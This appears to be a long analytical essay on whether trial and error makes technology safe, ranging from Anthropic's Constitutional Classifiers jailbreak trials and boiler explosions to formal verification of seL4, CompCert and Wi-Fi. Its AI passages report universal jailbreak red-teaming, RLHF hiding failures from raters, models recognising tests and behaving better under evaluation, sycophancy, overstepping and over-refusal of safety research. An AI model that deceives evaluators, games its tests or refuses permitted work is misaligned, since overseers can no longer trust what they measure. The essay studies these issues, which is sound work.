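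Beyer and colleagues also give the case against their own position. Small test sets let researchers with little money try many ideas, and 50 requests are plenty for detecting a very large effect. Harm in ordinary language may never have an exact definition, so gradually improving the judges may be the only practical course. Machine learning has also often advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved rapidly while researchers complained about the scores used to compare them. These are good reasons to keep using imperfect tests in research, but weaker reasons to trust a particular failure rate when deciding whether to release a model.

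### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best example of a language-model safeguard that improved under attack from outsiders. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid instructions for obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many thousands of example requests and answers, which are used to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

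In the first paid trial, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets answers to nearly all of a list of forbidden questions, here ten about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 people who took part spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

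One apparent success resulted from an ordinary software bug that let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Like the reward-code error in the previous section, the bug broke a rule that engineers could have specified precisely.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a version that was cheaper to run and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against the model without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost by 23.7%.

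In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge, about as much effort as in the first trial. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

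Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal in the first trial, since a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Participants did extract some harmful information. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks matter most because a novice needs reliable help with many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. This argument is plausible for a novice, but less so for someone who is missing only one step.

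Anthropic kept testing and redesigning the system, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The previous-generation version judged requests and answers separately, which testers learned to exploit. The next version, the exchange classifier, judged each answer together with the request. This was safer but took a lot of computation, so in the third version Anthropic added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity.

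The comparison counts "high-risk" flaws, which are strategies that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | High-risk flaws | Test queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Refusals in ordinary use | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
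| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Overhead has fallen dramatically, and Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for the production system when it guards Claude Opus 4. The improvement in safety is less certain, because the last row depends on a single flaw. If the production version were no better than the last-generation one, testers would expect about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that queries are independent. The trials also differed in the models guarded and, in some cases, in the payments and questions. The grading was automated too, though the language models that did it used lists of expected details, which is probably more reliable than just asking them whether an answer is harmful.

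Testers had spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. In the paid trial of the two-stage version, no single strategy got detailed answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the trial did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Against the last-generation version, testers found four strategies that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's. Each strategy took an average of 27 hours to find. Outsiders have so far confirmed Anthropic's claim that its classifiers make jailbreaks much harder to find. Anthropic has never claimed that the classifiers are unbreakable.

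### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

Trial and error has a better record when nobody is choosing the inputs to cause a failure. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test set and kept the designs that scored well. By the reasoning in the first section, this should have made the test unreliable. Recht, one of the two critics who had compared machine learning to alchemy, checked this with colleagues in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

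Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet test and by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order as before. Each percentage point that a model had gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If years of selection had mainly rewarded designs that exploited quirks of the old test, accuracy should have fallen most for the recent high scorers. Recht and colleagues therefore doubt that reusing the old test caused the drop. They think the new images were slightly harder and the classifiers could not handle even this small difference.

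If a similar result held for the refusal benchmark in the first section, the team would have been right to prefer the version that refused 98% of dangerous requests over the one that refused 91%. But it should not expect that version to refuse 98% of the dangerous requests someone else collected. A3, the automated system from the previous section, had this problem when its model was tested on another group's sycophancy benchmark.

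Claims about average behaviour have mostly held up in this limited sense, but most of the worst-case claims that were re-tested have not. This is partly because a single counterexample refutes a worst-case claim but barely changes an average, and adaptive testers search for counterexamples.

The two records are not perfectly comparable, though. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues were trying to break defences, whereas Recht and his colleagues were trying to repeat a measurement. ImageNet also measures whether a classifier recognises ordinary objects, which has little to do with whether a language model is safe. Researchers have re-tested few average-case safety claims as thoroughly, and the results would be hard to interpret because judges are unreliable.

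How developers word a claim also affects whether it holds up. Athalye and colleagues advise developers to state exactly what an attacker may know and change, and how accurate the model remains under attack, so that others can test the claim. They compare a final adaptive test to a held-out test, since if the developers alter the defence afterwards, someone has to design a new test. Adversarial training met this standard with a modest claim, so its developers never had to defend it as a way to stop every attack.

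## When does trial and error make a technology safe?

LeCun was right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Engineers also sold steam engines for decades before they knew how to stop the boilers from exploding. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson told this history as a warning to people putting computers in charge of dangerous machinery.

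### Exploding boilers

James Watt's engines ran on steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed high-pressure engines. These engines first came into wide use on steamboats, where explosions scalded people to death, hit them with flying iron or threw them into the water to drown. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097.

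Engineers added a valve to release steam when the pressure became dangerous and a lead plug that was supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers had quickly learned how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They had also designed the devices for careful operators, while real operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. When a boiler exploded, people usually blamed the owner or the operator and seldom the designer.

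Official inquiries began early but achieved little at first. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but nobody acted on it. In Philadelphia, the Franklin Institute spent six years studying explosions, with the help of the US government's first research grant for technology. Its reports disproved popular theories about steam, gave guidelines for safer boilers and urged Congress to regulate them. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one such bill, said he had never had an accident on a steamboat because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he travelled. Both countries passed laws that made owners compensate the families of dead passengers, in the belief that owners would then prevent explosions out of self-interest, but the number of explosions did not fall.

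Congress passed an effective law in 1852, after disasters had killed hundreds more people. Steamboat accidents declined, but the law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which kept exploding. Britain was also slow to regulate factory boilers. *State and the Steam Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a witness who told Parliament in 1870 that he could not understand why factory boilers, often run by inexperienced labourers, were not inspected at all.

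Britain enforced high standards in the late nineteenth century. By 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year there, compared with 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, which explains little of the 27-fold difference. American insurers and mechanical engineers eventually introduced uniform boiler codes.

Both the theory and the rules therefore came after the accidents. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a history of pressure vessels, also describes decades of largely empirical progress in which designers and operators learned from accidents. But experience alone cannot explain the figures for 1905. American engineers could have learned from the same explosions as British engineers, but Britain had by then enforced the lessons.

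Leveson calls trial and error a time-tested way to build up engineering knowledge. Engineers find out why something failed, correct it, and eventually write the correction into specifications and codes. But this is very slow, she says, so engineers in a maturing field start looking for methods of analysis early on. She also asked advocates of formal methods for evidence, writing in 1992 that researchers had done little to establish whether those methods led to fewer errors or safer programs. Strict rules can also delay a technology's adoption. Critics blamed extensive regulation for Britain's slow adoption of high-voltage electricity, though many British engineers replied that the rules reduced fires and injuries.

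### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, agrees that trial and error works well in most fields. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* he argues that it is likely to be an exception. He starts with what he calls the iterative design loop, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. His argument then has three steps:

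1. If the loop works for alignment, people will see the problems and fix them, and humanity will probably survive advanced AI.
2. The futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly futures in which the loop fails.
3. So anyone who wants to reduce that risk should concentrate on the ways the loop could fail.

None of this shows that the trial-and-error loop will fail. To argue that it will, Wentworth lists ways it can break, two of which his readers already knew. In a fast takeoff, AI abilities jump so suddenly that developers have to get the much more capable system right on the first try. In deceptive misalignment, a system behaves well to mislead the people watching it, so they learn nothing by trying it out.

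Wentworth spends more time on simpler failures, beginning with hidden problems. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers will fix some errors, but they will also write software that fails silently. Customers will still have problems, and nobody will work on them because the dashboard doesn't show them. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect, because people reward whatever looks good to them and the training favours mistakes they tend to overlook. His example is a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. This can happen even in weak systems with no intent to deceive. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

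A reader commented on the post that this "sets up a false dichotomy" between a loop that works and a loop that fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it might move developers far enough towards safety even if it could never get them all the way there.

Both points can be true of the same system. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure and human raters would notice 90 of them (the numbers are invented). RLHF removes 80 of the 90 and changes another five into forms the raters miss. The model now has 20 kinds of failure instead of 100, which is a large improvement. But the raters can't see 15 of the 20, so the hidden share rises from 10% to 75%. Whether the model is safer depends on how bad those 15 are, and the raters can't find that out by rating more answers.

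Wentworth answered that companies already have commercial reasons to train away any problem that customers notice. If that is enough, alignment researchers add nothing by working on RLHF. The reader thought there could be moderately difficult cases, where RLHF works only because people studied it beforehand or where early failures lead to better techniques. Wentworth considers such cases rare. He puts the probability that iterative design fails to align artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) close to 1, and says the examples in his post convey the main sources of this intuition. That is a lot of confidence to base on examples, because someone could accept that the loop can break in all of these ways and still think it usually won't.

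### What nobody thinks to measure

The loop can also break because people don't know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. Asking the AI what to worry about may not help. A medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder, with two advisers who disagreed about it, could not tell which was right unless he knew a good deal of chemistry or risked an explosion. The same difficulty arises in choosing experts, since it takes some expertise to recognise a good one.

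His historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory trial would not have shown its effects on a population over decades. The case is less clear than he suggests, because doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and some of the damage came from people failing to act on that knowledge.

The last problem, which Wentworth considers the most fundamental, is that trial and error can improve a measure while the measure gradually stops representing what people care about. In the terms of the first section, this is a failure of validation. Wentworth explains it by quoting Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work, but cannot learn by trial and error whether a vote for Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police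 force can learn by experiment how to reduce reported crime, and may end up discouraging people from reporting it.

Christiano himself is less pessimistic, because he thinks researchers can study such failures in the laboratory before they become dangerous. This seems right for hidden problems. A researcher could train a small model with raters who overlook a known kind of mistake, then count how often the model makes it. The robot hand was in effect such an experiment. Harms that take decades to appear, and deception that only a much more capable model could manage, seem harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

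How much researchers can learn now about making future AI systems safe depends on how closely those systems resemble current ones. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, expects future systems to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of today's models. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he concludes that researchers can use current models to develop and test safety techniques for more powerful ones. He also doubts that a technique that shows no sign of working today will work later.

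The results in earlier sections give him some support, since the training methods that Chen and colleagues' AI agents discovered still worked on larger models. However, adversarial training for image classifiers becomes less effective as models grow. Lessons from current models can evidently carry over to larger ones, but developers have to check each lesson, and they can only do that on models that already exist.

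### Alchemists and soldiers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. In the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science", they describe AI alignment as a field in its infancy. They accept that engineering usually matures by trial and error. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the book's website, they point out that early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and that submarine engineering matured partly as a result. But they think learning about superintelligence this way would be too dangerous for humanity.

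Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts AI development with a space mission. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in tests, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. But they have precise methods for reaching unfamiliar places, while AI companies have no comparably precise methods for giving a system particular goals. A space agency can also pay for another attempt after a failure. The book's comparison is therefore harsher than the one Rahimi made in 2017. Rahimi wanted machine learning researchers to do better experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that if the decisive experiment fails, nobody will survive to learn from it.

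The history of alchemy also supports a more hopeful reading. Guzey, in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, notes that an observer of alchemy in 1700 would have seen hundreds of years of failure, just as better equipment and more systematic study were turning it into chemistry. Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Mechanize is a company defending its own work against people who say it will destroy the world, but the complaint is partly fair here, because the comparison with alchemy describes an immature field without showing how immature alignment research is.

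*IABIED* (2025), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, suggests that AI safety is less like alchemy than like training an army that won't stage a coup. Alchemists failed consistently because they needed nuclear physics to turn lead into gold. A government can run plenty of tests that suggest its soldiers will usually obey, and it is no great mystery why they sometimes don't. It is harder to check that their training will hold in untested circumstances.

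This is the better description of the evidence so far, since AI safety training often does work on the cases developers measure. But it is less reassuring than it sounds. Governments understand soldiers' motives because soldiers are people, and governments also have centuries of coups to learn from. The analogy also assumes that a country can try again after a coup, while Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people would get a second try with superintelligence. The blogger is perhaps 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, but he agrees that the risks would be unacceptable if unaided humans built superintelligence.

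### Four conditions for a working loop

These arguments and the history of boilers suggest that trial and error can make a technology safe under four conditions. Someone has to notice the failures. People must be able to find the cause, or their remedy may do as little as the lead plugs did. They have to survive the failure in order to try again. And where developers rely on tests, the tests have to resemble actual use, or the technique will improve only in testing.

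High-pressure boilers met only some of these conditions. Explosions were obvious, and society survived them. But engineers did not understand the causes for decades, and they designed safety devices for operators quite unlike the real ones. Boilers eventually became safe, but not knowing the causes delayed this and led to many more deaths. Trial and error would not work at all if nobody noticed a failure or nobody survived it.

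Developers often see the failures that users or staff run into. They discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy and Mythos Preview's overstepping this way, but only after evaluations had missed them.

There is less direct evidence that training hides failures, but judges that favour apologetic answers could teach a model to look safer than it is, and so could mistakes like Anthropic's reward-code error. Neither is a confirmed case of what Wentworth describes, but confirmed cases will be scarce if his argument is right.

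Barak argues that developers should care even more about detecting truly dangerous uses than about refusing them. An attacker needs to get past a refusal only once, but has to avoid detection on every attempt. The attacker in the first section makes 1,000 attempts and will probably succeed at least once. If a monitor independently flags 1% of attempts, the chance that all 1,000 go unnoticed is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The real advantage is smaller, because a disguise that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again, and a flag is useless unless someone investigates it. Barak also acknowledges that monitoring threatens privacy. Still, even a weak monitor can reveal failures that a refusal rate would not.

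AI developers can sometimes find the cause of a fault, as Anthropic did when a Claude model too often refused to help with safety research. But OpenAI took months to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins, and during a delay that long, the fault can enter the next model.

Developers can reduce a failure without understanding it, as Chen and colleagues' agents did by searching for methods that scored well. Barak similarly disputes the claim that nobody can align a system without understanding it. He argues that companies and complex software already behave acceptably, though nobody understands them completely, because people hold them to regulations, contracts and technical specifications. (Whether anyone can write adequate specifications for AI models is a separate dispute.) But developers who don't know what caused a failure can't tell when their fix will stop working, and the engineers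 who fitted safety valves had the same problem.

**Can people survive the failures?** People have survived AI failures so far, and developers have usually been able to reverse them, as OpenAI did by rolling back an update to GPT-4o. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this because it can't recall the copies.

Whether trial and error can make more powerful systems safe depends largely on how many attempts people get before a failure they cannot undo. A fast takeoff could reduce that number to one, but a slow takeoff does not guarantee enough attempts either. Barak cites aviation, which now has about one fatal accident per 16 million commercial flights. The death rate per passenger kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, halving about every seven and a half years. He does not expect AI developers to have 50 years. They also have to guard against many more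 kinds of failure than a plane not landing safely.

People also disagree about whether a catastrophe would be irreversible. A contributor to the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* thinks there is a huge range of ability in which AI systems would outperform human experts but still be unable to take over the world on their own. The outcome in that range would depend on how people responded, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Barak claims that humanity can survive even a misaligned superintelligence. Bayesian Investor thinks the answer depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. In this view, an AI that gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level would almost certainly be able to defeat humanity, while one that took a decade to become clearly smarter than people probably would not. No experiment can settle this in advance, so the survival condition depends on forecasts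 much more than the other conditions do.

### When a model recognises the test

Making tests resemble real use is getting harder, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. An engineer could misjudge the conditions a boiler would face, but being inspected did not change how the boiler performed.

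A little arithmetic shows how this could distort the results. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *q* of real uses, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. If recognition is unrelated to the model's tendency to misbehave, the failure rate that developers measure is

*q* × (1 − *r*).

If *q* is 10%, raising *r* from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured failure rate from 9.8% to about 7.9%. The developers would record nearly a fifth fewer failures, although nothing had changed for users. If the model recognised 90% of tests, they would measure a failure rate of 1%.

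The actual effect could be smaller or larger than the formula predicts. A model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and still behave as it would have otherwise, which leaves the measurement unaffected. But the scenarios that developers write to tempt a model into misbehaving may be the easiest to recognise. The model would then behave well in the cases where it was otherwise most likely to fail, and the measured rate would fall by more than predicted.

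It is difficult to measure how often a model recognises a test. The model may write in its chain of thought that it suspects one, but it may also recognise a test without saying so. If training discourages such remarks, perhaps by accident, the measured rate will fall even though the tests are just as easy to spot.

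## What does a proof about a program guarantee?

A proof about a program covers every input in the specification, including those nobody tests, so a program that behaves well only during testing can't be proved correct. In 1992, Leveson asked for evidence that proofs make programs safer. Since then, engineers have verified whole programs, and outsiders have spent years looking for errors in them.

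### From specification to checked proof

Formal verification takes four steps:

1. Engineers write the specification in mathematical notation.
2. They build a mathematical model of the program and of the machine that runs it, including what each instruction does to the computer's memory.
3. They prove that the model meets the specification, usually with software that fills in the routine steps.
4. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

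The proof checker is small so that people can inspect it thoroughly. The software that helps find the proof may be huge and contain errors, but those errors do no harm if the checker rejects every bad proof.

Binary search, for example, finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. It checks at most 30 entries in a list of a billion.

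The specification is that if the list is sorted, the program must return a position that holds the number, or report that there is none. The program keeps two positions, *low* and *high*, which mark the ends of the stretch it still has to search. On each pass it looks at the position

*mid* = (*low* + *high*) / 2,

rounded down. If the entry there is too small, the program sets *low* to *mid* + 1, and if it is too large, the program sets *high* to *mid* − 1.

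The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that if the number is in the list, it lies between *low* and *high*. This is true at the start because the stretch is the whole list. Because the list is sorted, if the middle entry is too small, so is every entry before it, and the program can discard them all. If the middle entry is too large, the program can discard it and every entry after it for the same reason. Each pass shortens the stretch, so the program must eventually find the number or run out of entries to check.

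The proof also has to show that *mid* never falls outside the stretch, which takes one line:

*low* = (*low* + *low*) / 2 ≤ (*low* + *high*) / 2 ≤ (*high* + *high*) / 2 = *high*.

This is correct for the integers of ordinary mathematics, which have no upper limit. But many programs store an integer in 32 binary digits, so the largest they can hold is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum above this limit wraps round to a negative number. Suppose a list has 1.6 billion entries and the number is in the upper half. On the second pass, *low* is 800,000,000 and *high* is 1,599,999,999. They add up to 2,399,999,999, which the computer stores as −1,894,967,297, so *mid* comes out as −947,483,648. The list has no such position, and the program stops with an error.

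In *Extra, Extra*, Joshua Bloch (2006) reported that Jon Bentley had proved this program correct and then tested it in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, but the error went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had made the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

Bentley's proof was valid, but it relied on an inaccurate model of the machine. His tests missed the error too, because it appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were impractical in the 1980s. With an accurate model, the proof would have failed at the midpoint calculation, because *low* + *high* can exceed the limit on integer size. One repair is to compute *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2, which never involves a number larger than *high*.

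Bloch concluded that programmers have to test even a program they have proved correct. His own post supports this, because a reader later pointed out that one of his fixes for C relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee. *A Survey of Binary Search* mentions many discussions about whether to blame the algorithm or the integer type. The algorithm was correct, but programs run on actual machines, where integer types have a limited range.

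### A verified kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so an error there can undermine every program on the computer. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues presented what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

Klein and colleagues worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. They proved that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the executable one allows. The C code therefore never departs from the abstract specification.

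Each proof pairs the states of the more detailed description with states of the simpler one. It then shows that for every step in the detailed description, the simpler one allows a step to a matching state. Repeating the argument for each step covers runs of any length.

The model lets user programs do anything, so the guarantee is worst-case and covers even programs written to attack the kernel. Klein and colleagues conclude that, as long as their assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash, enter an infinite loop or be exploited through a malicious request.

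The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years. That is still a lot of work for a small program, although AI systems that write proofs might reduce it.

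Much of the benefit came from attempting the proof. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before verification started in earnest, and verification found another 144. This is not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because student projects don't search for defects systematically, but 144 defects is still a lot for a program of that size. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them because of errors in the design or algorithms.

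Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct, as was the compiler that translates C into machine instructions. They also left 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel out of the proof. They accept the cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to reason about.

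### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler that mistranslates the kernel could make seL4's proof useless. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to find out how often compilers go wrong (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. A valid program has only one correct result, so if the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

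Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. For example, one patched version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its output behaves as the source program requires. Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in its front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more errors came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert's output assigned the number −44,432 to a field of 16 binary digits, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The model had omitted a limit on the size of a number, as in binary search. This time the next tool in the chain caught the mistake, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

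CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had run for the equivalent of six years on one processor without finding a mistranslation in the new version. Most optimisation takes place in a compiler's middle stages, and Yang and colleagues found errors there in every compiler they tested except CompCert.

In *Trust, But Verify*, John Regehr later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no mistranslations. With their optimisers off, GCC mistranslated one program and Clang, another popular compiler, mistranslated none. Ordinary development and testing can evidently make relatively simple code extremely reliable. But Regehr expected GCC and Clang to mistranslate a few programs in every million with their optimisers on, so proof seems to help most with complicated code.

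CompCert's developer replied that Csmith had also found cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. These failures didn't contradict the proof, because the compiler produced no output that could be wrong, but they were still faults for someone trying to finish a program.

### Where verified systems fail

CompCert's early errors were at the edges of the proof, and verified distributed systems show the same pattern. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, so that the copies stay consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors in three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found none, but they did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

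- **Connecting code (11 bugs).** This unverified code links the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, assumed that a request from a user would always arrive in one piece. When only part of one arrived, the server crashed.
- **Verification tools (3 bugs).** One tool reported that a program was correct whenever the software searching for a proof crashed. It would have approved any program at all.
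- **Specifications (2 bugs).** IronFleet's specification did not say that the system must carry out a repeated request only once. Fonseca and colleagues removed that safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers did not regard the missing requirement as a bug, because they used a different definition of the property they were proving. Their code handled repeated requests correctly, but a later change could have broken this without making the proof fail. A user who assumed the proof covered repeated requests would have been wrong.

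In the verified part of a system, an error survives only if developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools. Fonseca and colleagues think this helps explain why they found no protocol errors. By contrast, users and developers of four mature unverified systems reported 12 protocol errors in one year.

But those 12 were part of a sample of 555 bugs. Most of the others were in data storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked. A perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented only about 2% of the bugs in the sample, though a protocol error can be more serious than most other bugs.

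Derek Jones (2017) objected in a reply on a system-safety mailing list that a fair comparison would give every technique the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. Neither Fonseca and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues did this, so we cannot tell from their results whether proof is the best use of fixed resources.

Engineers often verify only a design, so programmers can still make mistakes when they turn it into code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) describes such mistakes in programs that follow Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the result, but it thinks these programs would have had vastly more bugs without a formal specification.

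### The Wi-Fi flaw

A proof can cover the right design but leave out an event that matters. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. In 2005, researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how to attack the exchange without violating either guarantee.

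The device numbers the packets it encrypts, and the encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same number twice with the same key. After the third message, it installs the key and starts counting. But messages can get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it gets no reply. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the device install the same key again and restart the count. The attacker can then decrypt packets and, with some types of encryption, forge them.

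The 2005 proof did not cover when the device installs the key. A variant of the attack worked on every device Vanhoef listed. Windows and Apple's iOS resisted the main version because they violated the official standard by ignoring the repeated message.

Vanhoef and his colleague Piessens proposed countermeasures, but in 2018 they found new attacks that bypassed them and proposed better countermeasures. In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model of the Wi-Fi standard detailed enough to reveal the original attack. With this model, researchers proved that some of the countermeasures were enough to protect the keys. Trial and error had shown them what the model needed to include, and the proof covered attacks that nobody had tried.

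### The sceptics and their answers

Long before these results, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs would never play the same role in software as in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem when colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* (Koenig, 2014) recalls the paper's point that only a tiny fraction of published theorems ever get this attention. De Millo and colleagues saw no prospect that long, tedious proofs about programs would get it. They also argued that real programs keep changing and often need extremely complex specifications.

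Koenig says the paper started a "firestorm". In a letter to the journal that published it, Allan Pomerantz, a business computing manager, called it the first article there he had enjoyed since 1973 and was grateful for its explanation of why he needn't bother with formal proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote in. Looking back on his *Letter to the Editor*, he says the paper made excellent observations but thinks it drew the wrong conclusions. In his view, it presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a fantasy believed only by naive enthusiasts, though he admits there were quite a few of them.

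Proof checkers have largely answered the objection about readers, because nobody needs to read half a metre of paper if a small program can check every line. In 2019, *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs*, a post on Lipton's own blog, described the CompCert result.

But a proof checker cannot determine whether the specification is right, so people still have to read and argue about it. Another version of the critique by DeMillo and colleagues opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: if someone replaces a vague intuition of correctness with a precise definition, how can they show that the two are the same? No proof solves this problem, which is called validation.

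The objection about change also has some merit. Klein and colleagues reported how fast seL4 could pass messages between programs, but the optimised code they timed was not yet part of the verified version.

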